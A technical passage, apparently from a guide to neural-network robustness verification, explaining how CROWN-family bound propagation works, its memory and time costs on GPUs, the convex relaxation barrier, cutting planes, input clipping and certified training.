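For a sum between −1 and 2, the upper line is (2/3)(x + 1). At x = 0 it allows an output of 2/3, the same as the relaxed mixed-integer program with tight constants. The slope a of the lower line can be chosen freely. Zhang and colleagues set a to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU.

CROWN then works backwards from the output:

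1. Write the quantity of interest, such as the predicted class's lead over a rival, as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each ReLU output by one of its two lines. For a lower bound, outputs with a positive coefficient get their lower line and outputs with a negative coefficient get their upper line.
3. Replace each neuron's sum by its formula in terms of the previous layer. This multiplies the coefficients by that layer's weight matrix.
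4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the inputs are left.

The result is a linear function Ax + c that never exceeds the lead. Its smallest value within an L-infinity radius ε of the input x₀ is Ax₀ + c − ε(|A₁| + |A₂| + …). For an L2 radius, the Euclidean length of A replaces the sum in brackets. When CROWN bounds many neurons together, A becomes a matrix of coefficients, with a row for each neuron being bounded and a column for each neuron in the layer CROWN has reached.

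In the two-neuron example, z has coefficients (1, 1) on y₁ and y₂. Multiplying them by the weight matrix gives (2, 0) on x₁ and x₂, so CROWN finds the exact range.

CROWN's bounds are no longer exact once the two neurons pass through ReLU units, so that z = ReLU(y₁) + ReLU(y₂). The true range of z is 0 to 2. Both upper lines are (y + 2)/2, and adding them gives z ≤ x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. For the lower bound, u equals |l|, so the slope is 1 under the rule of Zhang and colleagues. This gives z ≥ y₁ + y₂ = 2x₁, which can be as low as −2. Intervals give a tighter lower bound of 0, because ReLU outputs can't be negative. With a slope of 0, CROWN would also have given this exact lower limit.

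| Method | Range of y₁ + y₂ | Range of ReLU(y₁) + ReLU(y₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −4 to 4 | 0 to 4 |
| CROWN | −2 to 2 | −2 to 3 |
| CROWN with the best slopes | −2 to 2 | 0 to 3 |
| True range | −2 to 2 | 0 to 2 |

### Optimising the slopes

α-CROWN, from Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, searches for good slopes instead of fixing them by a rule. It treats the slope of every unstable neuron as a variable α, computes how the final bound changes with each α, moves all of them a small step in the direction that improves the bound, and resets any value that has left the range from 0 to 1. Every choice of slopes in that range gives a valid bound, so the program can stop at any point and keep the best result so far.

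If the ranges of the hidden neurons are fixed, the best possible slopes give the same bound as a linear program. α-CROWN can give a tighter bound because the slopes in early layers also affect the ranges of neurons in later layers, and narrower ranges bring the two lines around each ReLU closer together. A linear program has to take the ranges as given, since treating them as variables would make the problem non-linear. Xu and colleagues also found α-CROWN 10 to 100 times as fast as solving the linear program. Optimising the ranges of hidden neurons is optional in auto_LiRPA, the software library behind α,β-CROWN. According to its *Bound Options*, the library optimises only the bounds of the last layer by default.

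Each step of the search repeats the backward pass and also computes a gradient. MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions*, a guide to α,β-CROWN's settings in MATLAB, gives a default of 100 steps, and the search stops early if 10 steps bring no improvement. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) reports that α-CROWN took between 1.2 and 66 seconds per image on six classifiers of digits and CIFAR-10 pictures. β-CROWN, which adds branch and bound, took between 63 and 307 seconds on the same networks.

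### Where the cube comes from

CROWN needs the range of each unstable neuron before it can draw the two lines around it. It therefore has to bound the second layer, then the third, and so on up to the output, with a separate backward pass for each.

Suppose the network has L layers of n neurons. The pass for layer k starts with a coefficient matrix of n rows, one for each neuron in that layer. It then multiplies this matrix by an n × n weight matrix for each of the k − 1 layers before it. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications, so layer k costs (k − 1)n³. The ReLU steps only rescale columns, which takes n² multiplications and hardly matters. Adding up all the layers gives

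(0 + 1 + 2 + … + (L − 1)) · n³ = L(L − 1)/2 · n³

which is of order L²n³. Lower and upper bounds each need their own coefficients, and this doubles the total.

A forward pass takes Ln² multiplications, so CROWN takes about as much computation as (L − 1)n forward passes. For seven layers of 1,024 neurons, that is roughly 6,000 passes, well below the 100,000 that Cohen and colleagues used, one per noisy copy, to certify one image by smoothing. For seven layers of 65,536 neurons, it is about 390,000.

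Measured times grow more slowly than the formula predicts. On one processor core, Zhang and colleagues needed 16.7 seconds per image to find a certified L-infinity radius for a CIFAR-10 network with seven layers of 1,024 neurons, and 49.3 seconds for one with six layers of 2,048. These times include repeated trials with different radii. The time roughly tripled, whereas the formula predicts almost a sixfold increase. Part of the difference arises because the formula uses the same width for every layer, but the input layer has 3,072 values in both networks. With the real input size, the predicted increase is about fourfold.

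CROWN-IBP, a faster variant, uses intervals for all the hidden neurons and runs a single backward pass from the output. With ten classes, the coefficient matrix then has about ten rows instead of thousands, and the method takes roughly as much computation as one forward pass per rival class. However, its bounds are much looser. In *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, Müller, Serre and colleagues (2020) compared CROWN-IBP with their GPU program, GPUPoly, which computes bounds as tight as those of full CROWN. On three networks with ordinary training, GPUPoly certified 20,695 images and CROWN-IBP certified none.

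### Estimating memory by hand

A dense coefficient matrix takes up

rows × columns × 4 bytes

in 32-bit numbers. A convolutional layer with 64 channels on a 32 × 32 grid has 65,536 neurons. Between two such layers, the matrix has about 4.3 billion entries and takes 17 GB. This is already too much for a GPU with 16 GB. A card with 24 GB doesn't have enough room either if the program computes lower and upper bounds together, because it then needs two matrices, plus space for the result of each multiplication.

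Bound propagation needs far too much memory for photographs at full resolution. VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 layers of weights, takes an input of 224 × 224 pixels with three colours, or 150,528 numbers. Its first convolution has 224 × 224 × 64 neurons, about 3.2 million. The dense matrix from these neurons back to the input has 483 billion entries and takes 1.9 TB, about the combined memory of 80 GPUs with 24 GB each.

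A good verifier never builds this matrix. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) points out that intervals are exact for a linear layer that takes its values directly from the input, so a verifier can skip the backward pass there. But the second convolution of VGG-16 also has 3.2 million neurons, and its inputs depend on each other. A dense matrix from the second convolution to the first would take 41 TB.

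### Using the structure of convolutions

Nearly all of those 41 TB would be zeros. A neuron in a convolutional layer takes input from only a small window of the previous layer, and only the neurons in that window can have nonzero coefficients. Müller and colleagues give a rule for how the window grows as the backward pass goes on. If it is w neurons wide at one layer, then one layer further back its width is

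(w − 1)s + f

where f is the width of the filter and s is the stride, the number of positions that the filter moves at each step. The calculation starts with a single neuron, so w = 1. For VGG-16's second convolution, with 3 × 3 filters and a stride of 1, the window covers 3 × 3 positions in the first convolution. With 64 channels, that makes 576 coefficients per neuron, and the matrix shrinks from 41 TB to 7.4 GB.

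The saving shrinks with depth because the window grows at every layer. The following figures are for a network with 3 × 3 filters and a stride of 1, where every layer has 65,536 neurons on a 32 × 32 grid. They don't account for the smaller windows at the edges of the image.

| Layers back | Window | Memory for one coefficient matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 3 | 0.15 GB |
| 2 | 5 × 5 | 0.42 GB |
| 5 | 11 × 11 | 2.0 GB |
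| 10 | 21 × 21 | 7.4 GB |
| 16 | whole grid | 17 GB |

After 16 layers, the window covers the entire picture and the matrix is dense. A single fully connected layer also makes the matrix dense, since each of its neurons depends on every neuron in the layer before it.

The saving also depends on software that stores only the nonzero coefficients. Müller and colleagues report that GPU versions of CROWN built on standard matrix routines ran out of memory at about 170,000 neurons. GPUPoly packs the coefficients in each window into small dense matrices, and it handled a network of 967,000 neurons on a GPU with 16 GB. SCEPTER, the program in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), also stores blocks of coefficients and never allocates the full matrix. Weights can cause the same problem when a program writes a convolution out as an explicit matrix. *Just-In-Time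 Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) describes a verifier that does this for CIFAR-10 images, and recommends applying the convolution directly for larger inputs. α,β-CROWN offers a "patches" mode, which takes advantage of the windows, and a "matrix" mode, which MathWorks describes as slower but able to handle more architectures. A user whose network works only in matrix mode should plan for enough memory to hold the dense matrix.

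### Chunks and stable neurons

The rows of a coefficient matrix don't depend on each other, so a program can bound a few thousand neurons at a time and reuse the same memory for the next group. With 8 GB available for the matrix, a 17 GB matrix needs three chunks and a 1.9 TB matrix needs about 240. The chunks run one after another, so the limit becomes running time instead of memory. Chunking doesn't change the bounds or the amount of arithmetic, although very small chunks leave part of the GPU idle.

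Skipping stable neurons saves time and memory. If intervals show that a neuron is stable, tightening its range adds nothing. GPUPoly therefore starts with a quick interval pass and removes the rows of all stable neurons. It checks again during the backward pass and removes the rows of any other neurons it finds to be stable. If a tenth of the neurons in a layer are unstable, the 17 GB matrix shrinks to 1.7 GB.

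How much this helps depends mainly on how the network was trained. Müller and colleagues ran GPUPoly on two versions of ResNet18, a network of 558,000 neurons. On the version trained on adversarial examples from PGD, GPUPoly took a median of 397 seconds per image at a radius of 1/500. On the version trained with DiffAI, a method that minimises a guaranteed bound on the error, it was about 23,000 times as fast, with a median of 16.9 milliseconds, even though the radius was 8/255, almost 16 times as large. But the DiffAI version classified only 372 of 1,000 test images correctly, against 823 for the PGD version.

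The median runtime on networks trained this way is a poor basis for a schedule. GPUPoly finished most images almost immediately, but took orders of magnitude longer on a few because it couldn't skip enough neurons.

To protect against rounding errors, GPUPoly replaces each coefficient with a small interval that contains every value rounding could produce. This doubles the memory and more than doubles the number of operations. The version of CROWN-IBP that Müller and colleagues tested has no such protection.

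### Dividing the weights between two GPUs

When a network doesn't fit on one GPU, one remedy is to add another. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques from large-model training for use in α,β-CROWN and measured the savings on two 48 GB GPUs.

The first technique, fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), divides only the storage of the weights, so each GPU keeps half of every weight matrix. Shortly before processing a layer, the GPUs exchange halves to assemble the full matrix, which they discard after use. Every GPU still does the complete calculation in the same order, so the bounds are identical to the last bit. On wide, fully connected networks, CROWN's peak memory fell by 34–39%.

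| Width | Layers | Peak on one GPU | Peak on each of two GPUs | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 4 | 3.8 GB | 2.5 GB | 34% |
| 8,192 | 4 | 14.8 GB | 9.8 GB | 34% |
| 4,096 | 8 | 16.7 GB | 10.2 GB | 39% |

For networks up to 1,024 neurons wide, the saving in peak memory was negligible. Before the bounds calculation began, the memory in use on the wide networks was 82–90% lower than on one GPU, but most of that advantage disappeared during the backward pass, because each GPU has to hold the full coefficient matrices. Vorobyov and Ilyushin estimate the peak as

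h²(d/P + 1 + C)

numbers, for d layers of width h on P GPUs. The 1 stands for the weight matrix currently in use, and C for the coefficient matrices in memory at the same time. Additional GPUs reduce only the first term. With four layers and C = 2, the peak never falls below half of what a single GPU needs, no matter how many GPUs share the weights.

For two GPUs and four layers, this formula predicts a saving of 12–21%. The measured savings were higher, and dividing the weights can't account for the difference. Four weight matrices of width 8,192 take 1.1 GB, so moving half of them to the second GPU frees about 0.5 GB, but the peak fell by 5 GB. Vorobyov and Ilyushin attribute the extra saving to auxiliary buffers and fragmented memory in the single-GPU run, which FSDP partly avoids. If they are right, better memory management might achieve much of the saving on one GPU.

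### Slope variables

Dividing the weights across GPUs hardly helped once branch and bound ran. In a test on a digit classifier with six layers of 256 neurons, peak memory was 1,537 MB on one GPU and 1,541 MB on each of two. The network's weights take only 1.5 MB, and slope variables took up almost all the rest, about 1.5 GB.

The slopes take so much space because branch and bound handles many subproblems at once, and each has its own set. The subproblems share one copy of the network's weights, but the number of slopes is proportional to the batch size. The batch in this test contained 4,096 subproblems. With 512, peak memory was 212 MB. These two measurements imply that each additional subproblem takes about 0.37 MB, so a 24 GB card would hold roughly 65,000. Two short runs with different batch sizes are enough to make this estimate for any network.

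Slopes can take up most of the memory even before the first split. Vorobyov and Ilyushin also tested a large ResNet for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Its weights took up 95 MB and its slopes more than 4 GB, although α-CROWN proved the property without any branching. Peak memory was 4.61 GB on one GPU and 4.64 GB on each of two, because exchanging weights took more memory than it saved. On a medium-sized ResNet, using two GPUs lowered the peak by 3%.

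If α-CROWN also optimises the ranges of hidden neurons, each of these neurons can have its own slope for every unstable neuron in the layers before it. Six layers of 256 neurons, all unstable, would then have 983,000 slopes for the lower bounds alone, or 3.9 MB per subproblem. auto_LiRPA has an option to share one set of slopes among all neurons in a layer, which reduces this number by a factor of 256 but loosens the bounds slightly.

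An early version of the experiment seemed to show that FSDP used 27 times less memory during branch and bound. Vorobyov and Ilyushin traced this to a setting that automatically enlarged the batch in the single-GPU run, so the two runs did different amounts of work. The difference disappeared when they fixed the batch size. Comparing peak memory is meaningful only if both runs process the same number of subproblems.

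Open subproblems also take up memory until they are processed. Xu and colleagues processed 200 to 400 subproblems at a time on their CIFAR-10 networks, and switched to a linear-programming solver when 12,000 remained to be processed. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) reports that α,β-CROWN ran out of memory at a radius of 0.15 on two digit classifiers that had been trained at 0.1. It also warns that neither a time limit nor a cap on the number of subproblems strictly limits memory.

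### Dividing the computation

Tensor parallelism, the other technique that Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested, divides the multiplication itself between GPUs. Each GPU holds half of the weights and half of the coefficient matrices, and the GPUs add up their partial results after every second layer. For a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, peak memory per GPU fell from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB.

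In deeper networks, this saving makes the bounds looser. CROWN needs the range of each neuron to draw the lines around its ReLU. If the neuron lies between two divided layers, computing its range with CROWN requires another backward pass, with the GPUs communicating at every step. To avoid this, Vorobyov and Ilyushin used intervals for these neurons. Interval bounds don't account for dependencies between neurons, as in the two-neuron example, and the error multiplies from layer to layer. The growth factor is the spectral radius of |W|, which measures how much repeated multiplication by |W| stretches a list of numbers. For 256 neurons with weights of about 0.05 in magnitude, it is around 13 per layer.

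They compared the results with those of CROWN on one GPU:

| Network | Pairs of divided layers | Largest change in lower bounds | Largest change in upper bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 × 2 | 1 | 0.00000003 | 0.00000003 |
| 256 × 4 | 2 | 2.51 | 2.49 |
| 256 × 2, from VNN-COMP | 1 | 0.00000006 | 0.00000006 |
| 256 × 4, from VNN-COMP | 2 | 5.64 | 3.98 |
| 256 × 6, from VNN-COMP | 3 | 792 | 750 |

All these bounds are valid, since the changes only make them wider, but a lower bound that is off by 792 can't certify anything in practice. The ResNet-56 in the example by Brau, Piras and colleagues had a lead of 10.2 on its picture, and even an error of 5.64 is more than half of that. Tensor parallelism is therefore useful for very wide networks with one or two hidden layers. For deeper networks, FSDP saves less memory but leaves the bounds unchanged. All the tests used two GPUs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin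 consider dividing the slope variables the most important next step, but nobody has yet shown how to do it.

### Telling a memory failure from a time failure

A verifier may stop without an answer because it ran out of memory or time, or because its bounds are too loose. The remedies differ, so it helps to identify the cause before renting a larger GPU. The default values below are the ones MathWorks lists for α,β-CROWN.

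1. Check how the run ended. An out-of-memory error can come from the GPU or from the computer's main memory, so record the peak for both.
2. If the error came before the first split, during the CROWN pass, compare the GPU's memory with twice the size of the largest coefficient matrix. Use the patches mode if the architecture allows it, then lower the CROWN batch size, which processes the matrix in chunks. The default of one billion in effect turns chunking off. Neither change loosens the bounds.
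3. If CROWN finished but α-CROWN failed, the slopes are the likely cause. Reduce the number of rival classes that the program handles together, which is 32 by default. If that isn't enough, let neurons share slopes and accept slightly looser bounds.
4. If the error came after several rounds of branching, halve the batch of subproblems, which is 64 by default, and compare the peaks. A peak that falls by almost half points to the slopes in the batch. If it hardly moves, the waiting subproblems are probably filling the memory.
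5. If memory use stayed level until the time limit, the run failed on time. A GPU with more memory then helps only if a larger batch increases the number of subproblems per second, which a short test can show.
6. If the run ended normally with "unknown" or "unproven", it had enough memory and time for the method it used, and the bounds were too loose.

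## What to do when the bounds are too loose

A verifier may return "unknown" because the network has an adversarial example within the radius, so an attack is worth running before putting more computation into proofs. If the attack finds nothing, the user can tighten the relaxation, search the branches more efficiently, or train a different network. The first two options don't change the weights but take more computation. Retraining can greatly reduce the computation that proofs need, but it usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

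### How a robust network comes back as "unknown"

The two-neuron example from the previous section has inputs x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1 and computes z = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The true maximum of z is 2, but CROWN's upper bound is 3. Suppose the next layer has a unit ReLU(z − 2), and the predicted class's lead is 0.5 minus that unit's output. Because z never exceeds 2, the unit always outputs 0 and the lead is always 0.5, so the network is robust.

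CROWN can't prove this. Its limit of 3 for z gives the new unit's sum a computed range of −2 to 1, so CROWN treats a stable unit as unstable. The bounds then allow the unit's output to be as high as 1 and the lead to be as low as −0.5, so the verifier returns "unknown". α-CROWN gets the same result because this calculation uses only the upper lines, whose slopes are fixed.

In a deep network, the relaxation loosens the bounds at every layer. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) names three sources of looseness. The relaxation encloses each neuron separately, so it loses information about how neurons in the same layer move together. It computes the ranges in later layers from those in earlier layers, so errors carry over. Every unstable neuron also adds error, and wider ranges make more neurons unstable.

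No fast verifier can give tight bounds on every network. Li and colleagues cite a theorem that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee that its certified radius is at least a fixed fraction of the true radius, however small that fraction is.

### The convex relaxation barrier

The tightest convex region around a single unstable ReLU is a triangle, bounded below by the lines y = 0 and y = x and above by CROWN's upper line. CROWN must choose one lower line for each neuron, but a linear program can use both. Salman and colleagues proved that no method that relaxes each neuron separately can give tighter bounds than this linear program. Solving the dual problem, a standard way to obtain lower bounds in optimisation, doesn't give tighter bounds either.

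Salman and colleagues then measured how much a user would gain by reaching this limit. Their program, LP-ALL, solves linear programs to find the range of every hidden neuron and then the final lead. α-CROWN can give tighter bounds than a linear program that takes loose ranges as given, but not tighter than LP-ALL. At 10 seconds per linear program, LP-ALL takes about 11 days to check ten images on a network with 10,000 neurons. They solved around 100 million linear programs on a cluster of 1,000 machines, which took more than 22 CPU-years.

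The table shows results for digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. Robust error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies, either unmodified or under some allowed L-infinity perturbation. The exact solver had an hour per image, and the table gives a range where it ran out of time. "Certified" training minimises a guaranteed bound on the error.

| Training | Radius | Error without perturbation | Robust error, exact solver | Upper bound from LP-ALL | Upper bound from a fast backward pass |
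|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 2.05% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 0.1 | 3.33% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Certified | 0.1 | 4.09% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| Certified | 0.2 | 15.72% | 36.33% | 37.50% | 41.67% |
| Certified | 0.4 | 67.97% | 83.17% | 83.62% | 87.89% |

On the adversarially trained network, LP-ALL certified 38% of the test images and the exact solver certified at least 66%. So more than a quarter of the images were robust, but no method that relaxes neurons one at a time could certify them. The best such relaxation certified only ten percentage points more than the fast backward pass.

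Salman and colleagues also searched for the largest radius that each method could certify, using ten images per dataset. For digit classifiers with ordinary or adversarial training, the smallest radius at which PGD found an adversarial example was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius. On CIFAR-10 it was 1.5 to 2 times. PGD may miss smaller adversarial perturbations, so these factors are upper limits on how loose the bounds are.

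### Relaxations over several neurons

One way past the barrier is to still bound one ReLU at a time, but use its separate inputs instead of only their sum. In the example, x₁ is at most 1, so ReLU(x₁ + x₂) never exceeds 1 + x₂, and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) never exceeds 1 − x₂. Adding these limits gives z ≤ 2, which is exact, and the verifier can now prove that the lead is 0.5. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) builds a tighter single-neuron relaxation that also gets past the barrier. Its fast version gave better results than the strongest method that the barrier allows.

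Multi-neuron relaxations go further and enclose a group of neurons in one convex region. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, proved that even these are incomplete, and checked their proofs in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics. One of their examples has two inputs between −1 and 1 and two hidden units:

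u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5), u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. The inputs (−1, −1) give u = (2, 0), and (−1, 1) gives u = (0, 2). Any convex region that contains both points also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where the output is 0. But no input produces that midpoint, because u₁ + u₂ is at most 1 whenever both units are active. The true minimum output is 1, but no relaxation that handles one layer at a time can give a lower bound above 0. Scaling up the output weights increases the error by the same factor, so the error can be arbitrarily large.

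A relaxation that treats several layers together would give exact bounds for this small network. Mao and colleagues make the bounds inexact again by inserting layers that pass their values on unchanged, which separates the two parts of the network. The same method works for any relaxation that covers a fixed fraction of the layers, even 99%. Only a relaxation of the whole network at once is always exact, and computing it is as hard as the original problem.

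Multi-neuron relaxations can still give exact bounds for functions where single-neuron triangle relaxations can't. A network that computes the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1 as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has a true maximum of 1, but the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5. Rewriting the network doesn't help, because the triangle relaxation is inexact for every ReLU network that computes this function. With multi-neuron relaxations, every continuous piecewise linear function has some network for which the bounds are exact. But the general construction doesn't help a verifier, because it builds the exact bounds into the network and so requires knowing them in advance.

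Tighter relaxations can also reduce branching. In the worst case, branch and bound needs no more subproblems with the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation than with a single-neuron relaxation, and Mao and colleagues give an example where the tighter relaxation needs exponentially fewer. However, each subproblem takes longer. Li and colleagues report that the running time of multi-neuron relaxations ranges from the cube of the width, as for CROWN, to exponential, depending on how many constraints the user allows.

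### Making the search use its own splits

Branch and bound also solves the example. If x₁ + x₂ is at most 0, the first ReLU outputs 0 and z is at most 2, so this branch closes at once. If x₁ + x₂ is at least 0, the program also splits on x₁ − x₂, and both resulting branches close, for a total of three.

Each split also restricts the inputs, but CROWN cannot use that restriction. Suppose a branch requires x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 and the backward pass arrives at 2x₁ − x₂. The minimum over the whole square of inputs is −3, at x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1, but that point violates the constraint. The minimum within the branch is −1. A linear program would find it, but linear programs are slow to solve and hard to parallelise on a GPU.

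β-CROWN, introduced by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, subtracts a multiple of the split constraint from the function. Since x₁ − x₂ is never negative in this branch,

2x₁ − x₂ ≥ 2x₁ − x₂ − β(x₁ − x₂) for any β ≥ 0

Raising β from 0 to 1 turns the right-hand side into x₁ and raises its minimum over the square from −3 to −1. The program gives every split neuron its own β and uses gradient steps to improve these values together with the slopes α. Any non-negative β gives a valid bound, so the program can stop optimizing early. If several splits contradict each other, larger values of β can raise the bound until the branch closes, so the program doesn't keep splitting an empty region.

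Wang and colleagues report that branch and bound was up to a thousand times as fast with β-CROWN as with linear programs on a common set of CIFAR-10 problems. This saves time on each branch, with no tradeoff for the user.

### Cutting planes

A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear constraint that excludes some of the states allowed by the relaxation but none of the network's real states. In the example, z ≤ 2 is a cut because it removes the impossible values between 2 and 3. General-purpose mixed-integer solvers rely heavily on cuts, and they sometimes need no branching to solve a problem on which a GPU verifier times out.

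GCP-CROWN, introduced in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), combines cuts from a mixed-integer solver with branch and bound. The solver runs on the CPU with branching turned off and only produces cuts, while the GPU runs branch and bound and adds each cut to the bounds with its own multiplier, as β-CROWN does for splits. A single cut can involve neurons from any layers and the on/off variables of the mixed-integer program. GCP-CROWN was the first verifier to solve every problem in the oval20 benchmark, in under 5 seconds on average, and on the harder oval21 it proved twice as many properties as the winner of the 2021 contest.

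The mixed-integer solver becomes the bottleneck on larger networks. BICCOS, the method of *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025), instead derives cuts from branches that the program has already closed. Suppose it has proved that no counterexample has neurons A and B active and neuron C inactive. If a switch t is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one, this becomes the cut

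t_A + t_B − t_C ≤ 1

The cut helps when the closed branch contains splits besides A, B and C that the proof didn't need, because it then also applies elsewhere in the tree. If A, B and C are the only splits in the branch, the cut adds nothing, since every other branch already differs on one of them. Reluplex's conflict analysis saves work in a similar way.

### Clipping the input region

β-CROWN leaves one source of looseness in place. To save time, implementations usually compute the ranges of hidden neurons once, before the first split, and reuse them in every branch. In the example, the unit ReLU(z − 2) would keep its old range of −2 to 1. Even in the branch where z is at most 2, the old upper line allows an output of 2/3, so the lead could be as low as −1/6 and the branch stays open. The program then has to split this third unit too, which doubles the number of branches from three to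 six.

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) reports that recomputing all the ranges can take 10 seconds per branch for one network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons. The paper's method keeps the linear bounds from the first pass and only re-evaluates them over a smaller region of inputs, which takes 0.3 seconds.

Clipping uses the constraints from a split to tighten the bounds, and it can do this in two ways. Suppose two inputs each lie between −1 and 1, and a split requires x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. Since neither input can exceed 1, both must be at least 0. Relaxed clipping therefore shrinks the square of possible inputs to a quarter of its area, which raises the lower limit of a neuron that computes 2x₁ + x₂ from −3 to 0. Complete clipping keeps the constraint and finds the neuron's exact minimum, which is 1. With one constraint, this requires little more than sorting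 the inputs. With several, the program adjusts one multiplier at a time, which on a GPU was about 880 times as fast as the solver Gurobi at similar accuracy.

When the program splits the input region instead of the neurons, it can also clip away the part of a region that its bounds have proved safe. Zhou and colleagues tested this on three benchmarks: neural controllers (lsnc), the ACAS Xu networks, and networks used inside computer systems (nn4sys).

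| Benchmark | Change in subproblems with complete clipping | Time without clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | −96% | 115 s | 98 s | 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | −79% | 281 s | 150 s | 169 s |
| nn4sys | −52% | 1,581 s | 1,166 s | 2,846 s |

A large drop in subproblems is a poor guide to the time saved. On lsnc, complete clipping cut the subproblems by 96% but the time by only 27%, because each remaining subproblem took about 20 times as long. On nn4sys, it halved the subproblems but nearly doubled the time. Relaxed clipping was faster than no clipping on all three benchmarks, and Zhou and colleagues recommend leaving it on in every run.

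Complete clipping is useful for problems that would otherwise run out of time. Proving that a controller keeps a simulated quadrotor stable took 58 hours with relaxed clipping and 22 hours with complete clipping. For a larger set of starting positions, only complete clipping finished within the three-day limit, after 29 hours and about 1.5 billion subproblems.

On image classifiers, the gains are smaller. Zhou and colleagues compared the methods on the same hardware, and counted how many properties each one proved:

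| Benchmark | Upper limit | β-CROWN | BICCOS | Clipping with β-CROWN | Clipping with BICCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 29 | 20 | 25 | 22 | 27 |
| cifar10-resnet | 72 | 60 | 63 | 63 | 64 |
| cifar100 | 168 | 119 | 121 | 126 | 131 |
| tinyimagenet | 157 | 135 | 138 | 140 | 144 |

Across the four benchmarks, β-CROWN left open 92 properties that might be provable. Cuts and clipping together settled 32 of them. On oval22, GCP-CROWN proved as many properties as BICCOS but took twice as long on average. Zhou and colleagues give no results for GCP-CROWN on the two larger benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 contest, uses β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS together.

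### Training the network to be verifiable

If better searches don't settle enough inputs, the remaining option is to change the network. Certified training computes guaranteed bounds on the network's scores during training and minimises the loss calculated from the lower bound for the correct class and the upper bounds for all other classes. Interval bounds require the least computation.

This kind of training reduces the number of unstable neurons because it rewards narrow ranges. A neuron whose sum has a midpoint of 0.5 and a half-width of 1.5 is unstable. If training cuts the half-width to 0.4, the range becomes 0.1 to 0.9 and the neuron is stable. Training can also lower the midpoint until the neuron is always off and passes no uncertainty to the next layer. The half-width in each layer depends on the absolute values of the weights, so the network can keep it small only with small weights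 or many inactive neurons. Both limit what the network can compute, which helps explain the loss of accuracy.

The earliest versions of certified training used tighter linear bounds and required too much computation for large networks. Bounding each hidden neuron requires the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. Computing these sums exactly takes a separate pass for every unstable neuron and every input, so the work grows with the square of the number of hidden units. Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, estimated the sums instead. They multiplied the coefficients by random numbers from a Cauchy distribution and added up the products. The median size of the result over many draws equals the sum of the absolute values. A fixed number of random vectors is enough for all the neurons in a layer, so the work grows only linearly with the number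 of hidden units.

With this and other changes, Wong and colleagues lowered the proven upper bound on robust error from 80% to 36.4% on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity radius of 2/255. Part of that gain came from chaining several networks together, which raised the error on unperturbed images. The estimates can be used only for training, because a certificate requires an actual bound. The method still did not scale to ImageNet.

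The table of digit classifiers above shows that certified training makes networks easier to verify but less accurate. On the certified networks, which used the linear bounds of Wong's group, the exact solver finished every image within the hour, and even the fast backward pass came within about four percentage points of the true robust error at a radius of 0.1. At that radius, the certified network's error on unperturbed images was 4.09%, against 3.33% for adversarial training. With certified training at larger radii, this error rose to 15.72% at 0.2 and 67.97% at 0.4. On CIFAR-10, the loss of accuracy can be large even at standard radii. The DiffAI version of ResNet18 from the previous section classified fewer than half as many images correctly as the PGD version.

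Tighter bounds don't necessarily improve training. Salman and colleagues point out that interval bounds, though very loose on ordinary networks, gave the best verified accuracy at the time when Gowal's team tuned the training carefully. Training can produce networks on which these normally loose bounds are accurate, so the convex relaxation barrier matters less during training than it does for a fixed network. Mao and colleagues still see room for improvement, because existing certified training relies on single-neuron relaxations, which can't be exact for any network that computes even the larger of two inputs. They suggest training with multi-neuron relaxations instead, but leave the algorithms to future work.

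### Keeping the weights or retraining

If a network is already trained and can't be changed, the choice is between search methods. Relaxed clipping is worth using from the start. A good next step is BICCOS for image classifiers and complete clipping for controllers with few inputs. The guaranteed lower limit on the lead is a useful guide to whether further search will help. If it starts at −0.5 and rises by 0.1 with each level of splits, about five levels, or 32 branches, may be enough. If it starts at −50 and rises at the same rate, the search would need 500 levels, which is out of reach even with a 96% saving.

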